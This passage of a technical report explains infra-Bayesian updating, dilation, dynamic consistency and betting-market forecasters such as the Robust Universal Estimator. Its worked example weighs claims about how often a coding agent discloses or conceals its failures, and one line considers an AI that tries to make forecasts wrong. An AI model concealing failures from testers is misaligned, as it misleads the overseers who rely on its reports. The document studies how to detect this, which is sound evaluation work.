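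This can't happen with a single distribution. The probability of heads before the report is a weighted average of its probabilities after the two reports, so if one report raises it, the other must lower it. This is true of each distribution in the set, but the lowest probability of heads after agreement comes from the distribution in which the boxer is sure to lose, and the lowest after disagreement comes from the one in which he is sure to win.

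Dilation can cost an observer money. Before the report, a ticket that pays $1 on heads has a lower expectation of 50 cents, so an observer who uses the maximin rule would pay 40 cents for it. After either report, the ticket's lower expectation is zero and the observer would turn it down, so they would do better not to hear the report.

Other ways of updating a set don't always prevent dilation, and they have other problems. Dempster's rule calculates the new upper probability of X by dividing the upper probability of "X and L" by the upper probability of L. The Geometric rule does the same with lower probabilities. In the coin example, both rules still give heads the whole range from 0 to 1. Gong and Meng test these rules on an old puzzle about three prisoners, one of whom, chosen at random, will escape execution. The first prisoner asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die.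 If the first prisoner is the one spared, the guard can name either, and nobody knows how he would choose.

Before the guard answers, the first prisoner's chance of survival is 1/3. Suppose the guard names the second prisoner, and let q be the probability that the guard does so when he has a free choice. By Bayes' rule, the first prisoner's chance is now q/(1 + q), so conditioning every distribution gives an interval from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, and the Geometric rule gives exactly 0. By symmetry, each rule gives the same answer if the guard names the third prisoner instead.

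Someone whose probability for an event is certain to move in a known direction can be made to lose money whatever happens, which *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* calls sure loss. Before the guard speaks, a prisoner who follows Dempster's rule will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if he dies, since he thinks it is worth 67 cents. Afterward, he will pay 45 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if he lives. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so he spends $1.05 to get $1.

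### Plans that an agent abandons

Dynamic consistency requires that an agent still want to follow its best plan when a situation the plan covers arises. An agent that has one probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule always meets this requirement. Economists usually justify Bayes' rule by a theorem in the other direction, that any dynamically consistent agent that maximizes expected utility behaves like a Bayesian with some view of how its evidence arises. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews this theorem.

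Conditioning every distribution in a set breaks dynamic consistency. In their 2020 introduction, Appel and Kosoy (writing as Diffractor and Vanessa) show this with two possible environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a payoff.

- In COPY, the payoff is 1 if the agent's answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the payoff after tails is always 0.5. After heads, the agent gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

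The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. There are four plans that don't involve randomizing:

| Answer if the coin shows heads | Answer if it shows tails | Expected payoff in COPY | Expected payoff in REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
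| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5.

Now suppose the coin shows heads. This was equally likely in both environments, so it gives no evidence about which one is real. If the agent conditions each environment on heads, answering "heads" would get 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while answering "tails" would get 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for both answers, so they tie, although the agent clearly preferred "tails" before seeing the coin.

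This calculation leaves out the off-branch payoff, which is what the agent would have received if the coin had shown tails. The agent would then have said "tails", for a payoff of 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. That branch had a probability of 1/2, so it contributes 0.5 to the plan's expected payoff in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The heads branch also had a probability of 1/2. Adding up both branches gives:

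- For "tails", 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent is guaranteed 0.5.
- For "heads", 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent is guaranteed only 0.25.

With the off-branch payoffs included, the agent again prefers "tails". These payoffs matter because they differ between the environments. The agent already has 0.5 in COPY, so it can tolerate a low payoff there after heads. It has only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it needs the extra payoff there.

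Conditioning every distribution can also reverse a plan, which is a worse failure than a tie. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) show this in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, using another of Ellsberg's urns. It holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Their decision-maker considers every probability of red from 1/4 to 5/12 possible. One bet pays $1 if the ball is black or yellow, and the other pays $1 if it is red or yellow. The second bet wins with probability exactly 2/3, but the first could win with probability as low as 7/12, so the second is better.

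The decision-maker then learns that the ball isn't yellow, and may choose again. Conditioning every distribution on this gives black a probability between 4/9 and 4/7, and red a probability between 3/7 and 5/9. Black's minimum probability is higher than red's, so the decision-maker switches to black.

If neither bet paid on yellow, black would be the right choice from the start, because its probability is 1/3 and red's lower probability is 1/4. Once yellow is ruled out, the two versions of the problem look identical, but the best plan is red in one and black in the other. An updating rule that considers only the colors still possible can't follow both plans.

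### Carrying the off-branch payoff forward

Infra-Bayesianism solves this by storing the off-branch payoff alongside each distribution. Assume all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a nonnegative scale factor and b is a nonnegative constant. Its value is λE + b, where E is the expected payoff under μ. An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of a-measures that meets some further technical conditions. Its lower expectation is the smallest value of any a-measure in the set. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

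Aryal and colleagues describe the update in two steps. The first, called the raw update, cuts each distribution down to the branch that the agent observed. It doesn't rescale what remains, so the total still reflects how probable that branch was. The expected payoff from the other branches goes into the constant. If g is the payoff the agent would have received on those branches, then

(λμ, b) becomes (λμ restricted to L, b + λ × the expected value of g outside L).

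COPY starts with scale 1 and constant 0. After heads, the raw update gives it a scale of 1/2 and a constant of 0.5. For REVERSE HEADS, the raw update gives a scale of 1/2 and a constant of 0.25.

The raw update is enough to make the agent consistent. After the update, an action's lower expectation equals the lower expectation, before the observation, of the plan that takes this action on the observed branch and otherwise stays the same. If an action was part of the best plan, its lower expectation is therefore still at least as high as that of any other action.

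The second step is renormalization, which corresponds to making probabilities add up to 1. The agent calculates the lower expectations of getting 0 and of getting 1 on the observed branch. It subtracts the first expectation from every constant, then divides every scale and constant by the difference between the two expectations. In the example, getting 0 after heads has a lower expectation of 0.25, from REVERSE HEADS, and getting 1 has a lower expectation of 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5 leaves COPY with a scale of 1 and a constant of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS with a scale of 1 and a constant of 0. After renormalization, "tails" guarantees 0.5 and "heads" guarantees 0. Renormalization never changes the ranking of actions, because it subtracts the same number from all their values and divides them by the same positive number.

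The division is impossible if the two lower expectations are equal, which happens when nothing on the observed branch affects the worst case. This is the counterpart of conditioning on an event with probability zero.

If the set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. The raw update leaves μ restricted to L plus a constant k, the expected off-branch payoff. A payoff of 0 on the observed branch is then worth k, and a payoff of 1 is worth μ(L) + k. Renormalization subtracts k, which removes the off-branch payoff, and divides by μ(L), which gives the ordinary conditional distribution. With several distributions, the off-branch payoff remains, because each distribution has its own k and one subtraction can't remove them all. Aryal and colleagues checked the single-distribution case by running an infra-Bayesian agent with one a-measure and an ordinary Bayesian agent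 on four problems with two slot machines each, using the same random numbers. The two agents' results were identical. With larger sets, their program has to update only the corners, since the raw update is linear and creates no new ones.

The repair also prevents the loss that dilation caused in the bet on the coin. Suppose the observer plans to buy the 40-cent ticket whatever the witness reports, and then hears that the coin and the fight agree. The ticket's expected return is p/2 dollars from the agreeing branch and (1 − p)/2 dollars off-branch. The total is 50 cents for every value of p, so the observer still buys the ticket.

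Kosoy acknowledged in episode 14 of AXRP (2022) that an equivalent rule already existed. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published it in 1993, using preferences between policies and no a-measures. Pires explains that their method compares two actions after an event by giving both the same payoff h outside the event, then checking which combination the agent preferred beforehand. With sets of distributions, the preferred action can depend on h.

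Gilboa and Schmeidler paid special attention to the case in which h is the best possible prize. The agent then acts as if it would have received that prize had the observation been different. For many sets of distributions, this choice leads to Dempster's rule. The same result follows directly from the infra-Bayesian formula, in which an off-branch payoff of 1 gives any event the same new lower probability as Dempster's rule, and an off-branch payoff of 0 gives it the same one as the Geometric rule.

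In Hanany and Klibanoff's urn, an off-branch payoff of 1 leads to a bet on red, and a payoff of 0 leads to a bet on black. Each bet is right when yellow actually pays that amount. The prisoner who paid $1.05 for $1 made the mistake of using an off-branch payoff of 1 regardless of the bets he had made. An infra-Bayesian prisoner who knew that both tickets would be offered would count the first ticket in the off-branch payoff and refuse the second.

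Dynamic consistency requires violating what economists call consequentialism, the principle that preferences after an event should depend only on outcomes that are still possible. Pires adopts this principle as an axiom, and conditioning every distribution satisfies it. The principle is appealing because a payoff the agent can no longer receive seems irrelevant to what it should do next. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same credal set and the same observations can act differently because of such payoffs. But a decision-maker who obeys consequentialism in the urn problem gives up a guaranteed 2/3 chance of winning for one that may be as low as 7/12.

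Hanany and Klibanoff obtain consistency without infra-Bayesianism by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, selected according to the choice at hand. If yellow pays nothing, they keep distributions that give black a probability of at least 1/2 after the observation, and if yellow pays $1, they keep those that give it at most 1/2. A probability of exactly 1/2 meets both conditions, but no single probability works if there is also a safe option that pays 19/36 of a dollar on either black or red. To stay with the original plans, the decision-maker then has to give black at least 19/36 when yellow pays nothing and at most 17/36 when yellow pays $1.

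*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar result for statistical procedures that minimize the worst-case expected loss. Any criterion consistent with such a procedure agrees with Bayes' rule applied to the least favorable prior, the one that makes the lowest achievable expected loss as high as possible. That prior depends on the losses as well as the evidence. Like the infra-Bayesian update, each of these methods makes the updating of beliefs depend partly on payoffs.

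### Weighing a claim against silence

A tester with several partial hypotheses can give each a prior weight, as in ordinary Bayesian inference. The infra-Bayesian counterpart of Bayes' theorem updates each infradistribution separately, multiplies its weight by its likelihood, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. What changes is the likelihood. For an observation L and an off-branch payoff g, it is

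E(1 on L, g off L) − E(0 on L, g off L),

where E is the hypothesis's lower expectation. This is the amount of guaranteed payoff that depends on what happens in the observed branch. For a single distribution, the g terms cancel and leave the ordinary probability of L.

Suppose the hypothesis is a credal set and the off-branch payoff is a constant c between 0 and 1. If a distribution P gives L the probability P(L), the first expectation is P(L) + c(1 − P(L)), or c + (1 − c)P(L). This is smallest when P(L) equals the lower probability of L. The second expectation is c(1 − P(L)), which is smallest when P(L) equals the upper probability. Subtracting one minimum from the other gives

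likelihood of L = (1 − c) × lower probability of L + c × upper probability of L.

The following example illustrates this formula with numbers invented for this report. It compares claim A with claim S, which doesn't constrain the probability of disclosure, so its set allows every value from 0 to 1. Each claim has a prior weight of 1/2, and c is 0.5.

If the agent discloses a failure, the likelihood under A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95, and under S it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The weight of A rises to 0.95/1.45, or 0.66. If the agent conceals the failure, the likelihood under A is 0.05, because the probability of concealment under A is between 0 and 0.1. The likelihood under S is still 0.5, so the weight of A falls to 0.05/0.55, or 0.09, a much larger change than disclosure produces.

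More disclosures shrink A's lead over S. If we treat ten disclosures in a row as a single event, with an off-branch payoff of 0.5 for every other sequence, the lower probability under A is 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, and the upper probability is 1, which gives a likelihood of 0.67. S still gets 0.5, because its set includes an agent that always discloses and one that never does. A's lead therefore falls from a factor of 1.9 after one disclosure to 1.35 after ten. The factor after n disclosures is 1 + 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 1 as the supporting evidence grows.

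If the off-branch payoff is the same throughout, updating on ten disclosures one at a time gives the same result as updating on them together. After the first disclosure, the hypotheses are no longer plain credal sets with a constant of zero, so the second update has to start from the a-measures that the first produced. Multiplying 1.9 by itself ten times, which gives a factor of 613, would therefore be a mistake.

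Suppose the ten replies contain nine disclosures and one concealment, in a particular order. The upper probability of that sequence is 0.1 under A and 1 under S, and both lower probabilities are 0, so the update favors S by a factor of ten. Yet one concealment in ten is the most likely count for an agent that discloses each failure with probability 0.9, as A permits. An ordinary Bayesian who compared that exact rate with a 50 percent rate would favor 0.9 by a factor of about 40. A does badly here because the set for S includes a distribution that makes this exact sequence certain, and S gets half credit for it.

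The amount of credit depends on c. The table shows the weight of A after different observations, starting from 1/2:

| Off-branch payoff c | One disclosure | Ten disclosures | One concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

When c is 0, the likelihood is the lower probability. S gives disclosure a lower probability of zero, so a single disclosure eliminates S. After a concealment, both claims have a likelihood of zero and the update fails. When c is 1, the likelihood is the upper probability. Both claims give disclosure an upper probability of 1, so no number of disclosures can distinguish them, but a concealment still favors S by a factor of ten.

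Two testers can therefore start with the same claims and weights, see the same reply, and end up with different weights. If a concealed failure would have ruined the first tester's project, leaving a payoff of 0, that tester drops S after one disclosure. If the second tester's contract would have paid in full even with the failure concealed, that tester learns nothing from the same disclosure about the choice between A and S. The weights are specific to a decision, so one tester can't report them to another as the probabilities that the claims are true.

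A constant c is also a simplification, because in a real problem the off-branch payoff would vary with the outcome and the agent's plan. But the asymmetry between the last column and the others doesn't depend on the exact value of c. For any c above 0, one concealment favors S by a factor of ten. Disclosures support A overwhelmingly when c is 0 and not at all when c is 1, and for any c in between, that support shrinks as the run of disclosures gets longer. A claim that rules something out is easier to refute than to confirm when the rival claim makes no prediction. This is a reason to consider other ways of comparing claims, such as scoring them by bets.

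### What the weights on sets mean

A prior over sets is harder to interpret than a prior over ordinary hypotheses, because several partial hypotheses can be true at once. A tester who was sure of both A and S would give each a probability of 1, for a total of 2, so the weights of 1/2 can't be the probabilities that A and S are true.

Commenters on Gelb's 2025 series raised a related objection. One found it strange to assume the worst within each set but bring back a probability distribution over the sets themselves. Another asked how anyone could justify assigning probabilities to the sets, instead of treating them with Knightian uncertainty too, if none of the exact hypotheses is true.

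The reply was that the exact truth may be missing while a coarsening of it is present, meaning a true but less detailed hypothesis such as "every other bit is 0". The respondent suggested starting with a prior over exact hypotheses that favors simple ones, which would take far too much computation to use. Each exact hypothesis is then replaced with a manageable set that contains it, and its weight is transferred to that set. The weight of A is then the total weight of the exact hypotheses it replaced. This isn't the probability that A is true, since some of the hypotheses replaced by S may also satisfy A.

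This explains where the weights come from, but the update still differs from Bayesian updating on the original hypotheses. Each exact hypothesis behind S would assign a disclosure a definite probability, and the weighted average of those probabilities would be an ordinary likelihood. Replacing the hypotheses with a set discards that average, and the update uses the off-branch payoff instead. This loss is intentional, because the reasoner couldn't have computed the average anyway.

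The respondent also justified the weights as specifying how much a learner's regret under each hypothesis counts, rather than as beliefs. A learner can't do equally well under every hypothesis, because complex ones take longer to learn. A designer who doesn't want to use weights this way either can put Knightian uncertainty on the choice between sets, or ask for a guarantee that holds for every hypothesis in a class. The respondent noted that the formal papers on infra-Bayesian learning use this kind of guarantee, so their results don't depend on a prior over sets.

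## Combining many partial claims into one forecast

Under the infra-Bayesian update, two testers who see the same reply can end up with different weights, because the update depends on what each of them stood to gain. Another way to handle evidence is to give each claim a bettor. All the bettors bet against one shared forecast, which is an ordinary probability distribution. The forecaster chooses its probabilities so that the bettors as a group can't make money. If a claim is true and the forecast keeps contradicting it, that claim's bettor keeps making money. The forecast can't contradict the claim forever, because the bettor's total winnings are limited.

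In the coding agent example, claim A is that the agent discloses a failure with probability at least 0.9, and claim B is that this probability is at most 0.7. A ticket pays $1 if the agent discloses its next failure, and its price is the forecast probability p. A's gambler buys 0.9 − p tickets whenever p is below 0.9, and B's gambler sells p − 0.7 tickets whenever p is above 0.7. At a price of 0.8, A's gambler buys a tenth of a ticket and B's sells a tenth, so whatever one wins the other loses. The gambler for S, the claim about replying in English, never trades, because no price for disclosure conflicts with S.

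If the agent's disclosure rate is exactly 0.9, A's gambler gains an average of one cent per round from B's. B's gambler has a budget of $1, so it goes broke after roughly 100 rounds and stops selling. The price then has to rise to at least 0.9 before A's gambler stops buying, which brings the forecast into agreement with A's true claim.

### Converging to every true claim

Kosoy proved in 2017 that a forecaster can do this for a whole list of partial hypotheses at once. The list can be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let F(n) be the forecast after n observations, which is a probability distribution over the entire future. For a partial hypothesis M, let M(n) be the set of distributions over the future that M allows, given those n observations. The theorem states that for any countable list there is a forecaster F such that,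 for every M on the list and every distribution μ in M, with μ-probability 1,

d(F(n), M(n)) → 0 as n → ∞.

Here d is the distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution in the set. So if the actual distribution belongs to M, the forecast is certain to converge to M. If it belongs to several sets on the list, the forecast converges to all of them. For example, someone might repeatedly draw a ball from the urn with 20 red balls and put it back. With the claims "at most 25 are red" and "at least 10 are red" on the list, the forecast probability of red converges to the range from 0.10 to 0.25.

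When the number of possible observations is finite, M(n) is the set obtained by conditioning every distribution in M on the data. That method made agents abandon good plans, but the forecaster here makes no plans, so that problem does not arise. The theorem also holds if the true distribution depends on the forecasts, so it applies to an AI system that reads each forecast and tries to make it wrong, provided that the system's behavior satisfies the claim.

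The distance d is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. It compares two distributions by the expected payoffs of bets under each, counting only bets of limited size whose payoffs are similar for similar sequences. Sequences are more similar the later they first differ, so events far in the future matter less. Kosoy resets the scale at every step, because otherwise any two forecasts that agreed about the past would seem to be converging, and the theorem would be trivial.

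This convergence is weaker than that in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. If every second bit repeats the one before it, the forecast's probability that the next pair will match approaches 1, as does its probability for the hundredth pair from now. But its probability that every later pair will match need not approach 1.

### Why the gamblers' winnings are limited

A bet in Kosoy's market assigns a payoff to every possible sequence. The gambler pays the bet's expected value under the forecast and receives the payoff for the sequence that occurs, so every bet is fair according to the forecast. The proof depends on finding forecasts that no combination of gamblers can exploit.

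For any fixed bet, such a forecast is easy to find by putting all the probability on sequences where the bet pays the most. The gambler then pays that maximum in advance and can't get back more. But gamblers see the forecast and adjust their bets to it, so the forecaster needs probabilities that still work after the adjustment. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that they exist if the bets change continuously with the forecast. In the ticket market, 0.8 is a fixed point because the two gamblers' trades cancel at that price.

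To handle an infinite list of gamblers, Kosoy limits how much each can lose and combines them into one, giving later gamblers smaller and smaller weights so that the combined gambler's maximum loss is finite. The forecaster prevents the combined gambler from making a profit, so one gambler can win no more than the others lose. This limits each gambler's winnings, although the limit is higher for gamblers with smaller weights.

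We still need gamblers whose winnings would exceed any limit if the forecast stayed away from a true claim. If the forecast is at distance r > 0 from M(n), then because M(n) is convex, some bet has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in M(n) than under the forecast. Kosoy's gambler makes such a bet whenever r is greater than a tolerance ε. It bets at most r − ε, and its expected profit is at least r(r − ε)/2, whichever distribution in M(n) is the true one. Since r is greater than ε, the expected profit is at least a fixed fraction, ε/2, of the amount at risk.

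This step fails when a claim is nonconvex. Suppose the claim is that the agent's disclosure rate is either at most 0.7 or at least 0.9. A forecast of 0.8 contradicts it, but no bet on the next reply is favorable at every rate the claim allows. If a ticket pays 1 when the agent discloses, buying it at 0.8 loses money on average if the rate is 0.7, and selling it at 0.8 loses money on average if the rate is 0.9.

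Bets about the distant future take a long time to settle, so the gambler waits until its earlier bets are almost decided before making another. With odds this favorable, a gambler who kept betting without limit would, with probability 1, win an unlimited amount. Since its winnings are limited, the total it bets must be finite, so the forecast must eventually stay within ε of the claim. Using one gambler for each ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on makes the distance converge to zero.

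The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a tester who has watched 10,000 replies can't use it to judge how close the forecast has come to the true claims. The fixed-point argument shows that suitable forecasts exist but doesn't give a practical way to find them, and Kosoy deliberately left computational complexity out of the paper.

### The Robust Universal Estimator

In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published the Robust Universal Estimator, an explicit algorithm with a numerical error bound. It works with a finite number of claims and outcomes. In each round, it forecasts the outcome for every input the tester might choose.

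The algorithm measures error with the Hellinger distance. For two distributions p and q, the square of this distance is

D²(p, q) = 1 − Σ √(p(o) × q(o)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common. Between disclosure rates of 0.9 and 0.7, the squared distance is 0.033. The measure is especially sensitive near 0 and 1. The squared distance between rates of 0.99 and 1 is about 0.005, a hundred times that between 0.50 and 0.51. This makes sense for a betting market, because a single concealment refutes a rate of 1, whereas telling 0.50 from 0.51 takes thousands of observations. The distance from a forecast to a claim is the distance to the nearest distribution that the claim allows.

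The total wealth is 1. Each of the N claims has a bettor that starts with 1/(2N), so together they hold half. Nearly all the rest belongs to a "pessimistic" bettor, which bets that payoffs will be lower than forecast. A "uniform" bettor, which treats all outcomes as equally likely, has a tiny amount. Each round goes as follows:

1. For each input, the algorithm finds the forecast m that minimizes a weighted sum. Each claim contributes its wealth times 2D²(m, claim), and so does the uniform bettor. The pessimistic bettor contributes its wealth times ε times the expected payoff under m.
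2. Each claim's bettor takes the distribution q in its set that is closest to m.
3. The tester chooses an input and observes an outcome o.
4. The algorithm multiplies each claim's wealth by √(q(o)/m(o)) + D²(m, q), treating the uniform bettor in the same way. It multiplies the pessimistic bettor's wealth by 1 + ε × (expected payoff under m − actual payoff).

The first step is a compromise in which richer bettors have more influence. It is a convex minimization, which computers can usually solve efficiently. The uniform bettor is there to keep the forecast from giving any outcome zero probability, because the fourth step divides by that probability.

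In the fourth step, a claim gains if it gave the observed outcome a sufficiently higher probability than the forecast did. The square root makes the bets more cautious. If m were correct, √(q(o)/m(o)) would average 1 − D²(m, q), so adding D²(m, q) makes the bet exactly fair according to the forecast.

The total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome, because the algorithm chose m to minimize the weighted sum. At the minimum of a smooth function, a small step in any direction makes no difference to first order. Appel and Kosoy consider a small step from m toward certainty that a particular outcome will occur. The rate of change in the weighted sum along that step equals, apart from its sign, the change in total wealth if that outcome occurs. That rate is zero at the minimum, so the total wealth doesn't change.

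This limits how wrong the forecast can be about a true claim. The claim's bettor starts with 1/(2N) and can never own more than 1, so its wealth can grow by a factor of at most 2N. But if the claim is true, its wealth tends to grow whenever the forecast is far from it. Appel and Kosoy use this to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

sum over all rounds of D²(forecast, claim) ≤ ln(2N/δ).

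Each term is an average over the inputs the tester might have chosen in that round, weighted by how likely the tester was to choose them. With 100 claims and δ = 0.05, the bound is ln(4,000), or about 8.3. It doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so over 1,000 rounds the average squared distance is at most 0.0083. Appel and Kosoy note that this is close to the corresponding bound for ordinary Bayesian updating. The bound grows slowly with the number of claims, reaching only 17.5 for a million. But the algorithm has to find a closest distribution for every claim, so the computation grows with N.

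The bound applies to each true claim separately, so for ten true claims, the chance that at least one exceeds its bound could be as high as 10δ. The bound also does not cover inputs that the tester never tries.

The pessimistic bettor deals with a different kind of error. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a true claim that an option pays at least 0.7 on average. If the option really pays 0.8 and the forecast is 0.9, the forecast agrees perfectly with the claim but is too optimistic. Someone who acted on it would be disappointed every time. The pessimistic bettor profits from such forecasts, and this limits the total overestimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total over T rounds is at most

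√T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))),

for payoffs between 0 and 1. When δ is 0.05, this is about 4.1√T. The average overestimate is then at most 0.41 per round after 100 rounds, which is a weak guarantee, and 0.041 after 10,000. The rate ε is set to √(ln 2/T), up to a maximum of 1/2, so with 10,000 rounds the pessimistic bettor risks less than 1 percent of its wealth each time.

Many natural lists of claims are infinite. For example, the agent might disclose failures at a fixed but unknown rate, with a separate hypothesis for every rate from 0 to 1. Appel and Kosoy choose a finite number of representative hypotheses, widen each into a set that includes its neighbors, and run the algorithm on those sets. If every hypothesis is within Hellinger distance η of one of the N representatives, the bound becomes 2 ln(2N/δ) + 8Tη². With η = 0.01, 56 representatives cover every rate, and the bound over 1,000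 rounds is 16.2, an average of 0.016 per round. That average is about half the squared Hellinger distance between rates of 0.9 and 0.7, so the bound still allows sizable errors.

In 2026 Kosoy and Pathak showed how to learn one family of claims without keeping a list of bettors. In this family, unknown linear equations connect the input to the average outcome. Their learner represents what it has learned as an ellipsoid and enlarges the ellipsoid when the average of a block of observations falls outside it. They proved that the learner runs in polynomial time but that several small generalizations are NP-hard.

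### One round with claims A, B and S

Suppose A, B and S have equal wealth, and leave out the pessimistic and uniform bettors. Only the probability of disclosure matters here, so S allows everything. The algorithm has to find the forecast m that minimizes D²(m, A) + D²(m, B) + D²(m, S). The last term is always zero. For any m between 0.7 and 0.9, the nearest rate that A allows is 0.9 and the nearest that B allows is 0.7. Minimizing the sum therefore means maximizing

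√m × (√0.9 + √0.7) + √(1 − m) × (√0.1 + √0.3),

or 1.785√m + 0.864√(1 − m). The maximum is at m = 1.785²/(1.785² + 0.864²), which is 0.81. The squared distance to each of A and B is 0.0083.

If the agent discloses, A's wealth is multiplied by √(0.9/0.81) + 0.0083. Doing the same for the other cases gives:

| Claim | Change in wealth after a disclosure | Change in wealth after a concealment |
|---|---|---|
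| A | × 1.062 | × 0.734 |
| B | × 0.938 | × 1.266 |
| S | × 1 | × 1 |

Each column adds up to 3, so the total wealth doesn't change. The forecast is always among the distributions S allows, so S places no bets. It neither gains nor loses wealth, and it doesn't affect the forecast.

The next forecast uses the new wealth, so it is 0.817 after a disclosure and 0.783 after a concealment. After ten disclosures in a row, A has 1.52 times its original wealth, B has 0.48 times, and the forecast is 0.86. A's gains shrink as the forecast approaches 0.9, because the forecast then differs less from A's claim.

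After nine disclosures and one concealment, the infra-Bayesian update favored S over A by a factor of ten. Betting gives a more sensible result: A ends with 1.24 times its original wealth if the concealment comes last and 1.28 times if it comes first, while S's wealth is unchanged. S no longer gets credit for containing a distribution that would have predicted the exact sequence.

Including the pessimistic bettor would make little difference here. Suppose a disclosure pays 1 and a concealment pays 0, there are 10,000 rounds, and the pessimistic bettor is as rich as the three claims together. The forecast then falls from 0.810 to 0.806. But if S were the only claim, only the tiny uniform bettor would oppose the pessimistic one, and the first forecast would be close to zero. A low forecast can therefore mean either that a claim with money behind it predicts a low rate or that no claim addresses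 the question.

### What a bettor's wealth measures

Like the prior weights on sets, a claim's share of the wealth isn't the probability that it is true, because several claims can be true together. If the agent discloses 95 percent of its failures and writes only in English, A and S are both true. B gradually loses its wealth to A, so A ends up with almost two thirds of the total. S keeps the one third it started with, which would have been a different share if S had been listed twice.

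A claim can also stay rich because no other bettor opposes it. Without B, the forecast would always satisfy A, and A's wealth would stay the same however many failures the agent concealed, until the uniform bettor grew rich enough to challenge it. The algorithm guarantees that the forecast will approach the true claims on the list, but it doesn't guarantee that the false ones will be detected. A tester who wants to learn whether A is false should include rivals that would profit if it were.

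A large loss is more informative. The inequality behind the error bound implies that if a claim is true, the reciprocal of its wealth doesn't rise on average. The chance that a true claim's wealth will ever fall to a twentieth of its starting value is therefore at most 1 in 20, so a fall that large is good evidence that the claim is false. In the example, it takes eight concealments in a row from the start to reduce A's wealth that far.

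### Older and simpler tools

Sleeping-experts methods serve much the same purpose when each claim either gives an exact probability or abstains. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) describes a forecaster that averages the predictions of the "awake" experts, meaning those that don't abstain, weighted by their past success. After the outcome, it multiplies each awake expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the combined forecast gave to it. The weights of sleeping experts stay the same.

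For the coding agent, suppose A's expert predicts exactly 0.9, B's predicts exactly 0.7, and S's sleeps when the question is about disclosure. With equal weights, the forecast is 0.8. A disclosure multiplies A's weight by 1.125 and B's by 0.875, while a concealment multiplies A's by 0.5 and B's by 1.5. S's weight doesn't change, just as in the Robust Universal Estimator. *Sleeping Experts*, a set of lecture slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, explains this by treating a sleeping expert as if it followed the awake ones. The sleeping expert then always agrees with the combined forecast, so it can't gain or lose weight.

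Freund and colleagues measured a forecast's loss as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If N experts start with equal weights, the forecaster's total loss exceeds any expert's by at most ln N over the rounds when that expert is awake. For 100 experts, this is about 4.6. The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes and requires no assumption about probabilities. The computation is simple enough for very large numbers of experts, and their main example, sorting news articles by topic, uses one expert for each word in a vocabulary of about 100,000. Like wealth, the weights aren't probabilities of being true, and Freund and colleagues advise readers to regard them "simply as real-valued weights".

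Sleeping experts are limited because each one must predict an exact rate, so A's expert predicts 0.9 when A only claims "at least 0.9". If the agent's disclosure rate is 0.97 and another expert predicts 0.97, A's expert will lose weight to it even though A is true. In the Robust Universal Estimator, A's bettor would stop betting once the forecast rose above 0.9. Sleeping experts are enough if the tester is willing to state exact rates and only the next outcome matters.

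The idea of choosing a forecast that defeats the gamblers comes from defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed in 2005. In its original form, the forecaster announces only the probability that the next bit will be 1, and faces a gambler whose trades vary continuously with that probability. If the gambler would buy at low prices and sell at high ones, the forecaster announces a price in between at which the gambler does neither. If the gambler would buy at every price, the forecaster announces 1, and the ticket can't make a profit. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a tutorial, describes such predictions as coming "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes". It applies the method to several problems, including calibration, which requires, for example, that events forecast at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. A tester who only needs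 forecasts with a good record of this kind can use defensive forecasting without writing down any claims about the agent.

Logical induction uses a similar market, in which traders bet on mathematical statements that may later be proved or disproved. This suits uncertainty about the result of a calculation that is too long to carry out, while Kosoy's adaptation deals with random observations. Like the 2017 theorem, logical induction mainly provides guarantees about the long run, so it would be of little practical help to a tester with a few hundred replies.

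Someone who only wants to know whether a claim is false can use a statistical tool called a test martingale, which doesn't require a shared forecast. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim, at odds that give no expected profit under any distribution the claim allows. The gambler's money at any point is called an e-value, and a large e-value is evidence against the claim. The method works for composite hypotheses, which contain more than one distribution. Most partial hypotheses are composite. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that, if the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can therefore check the gambler's money after every reply and stop at any time.

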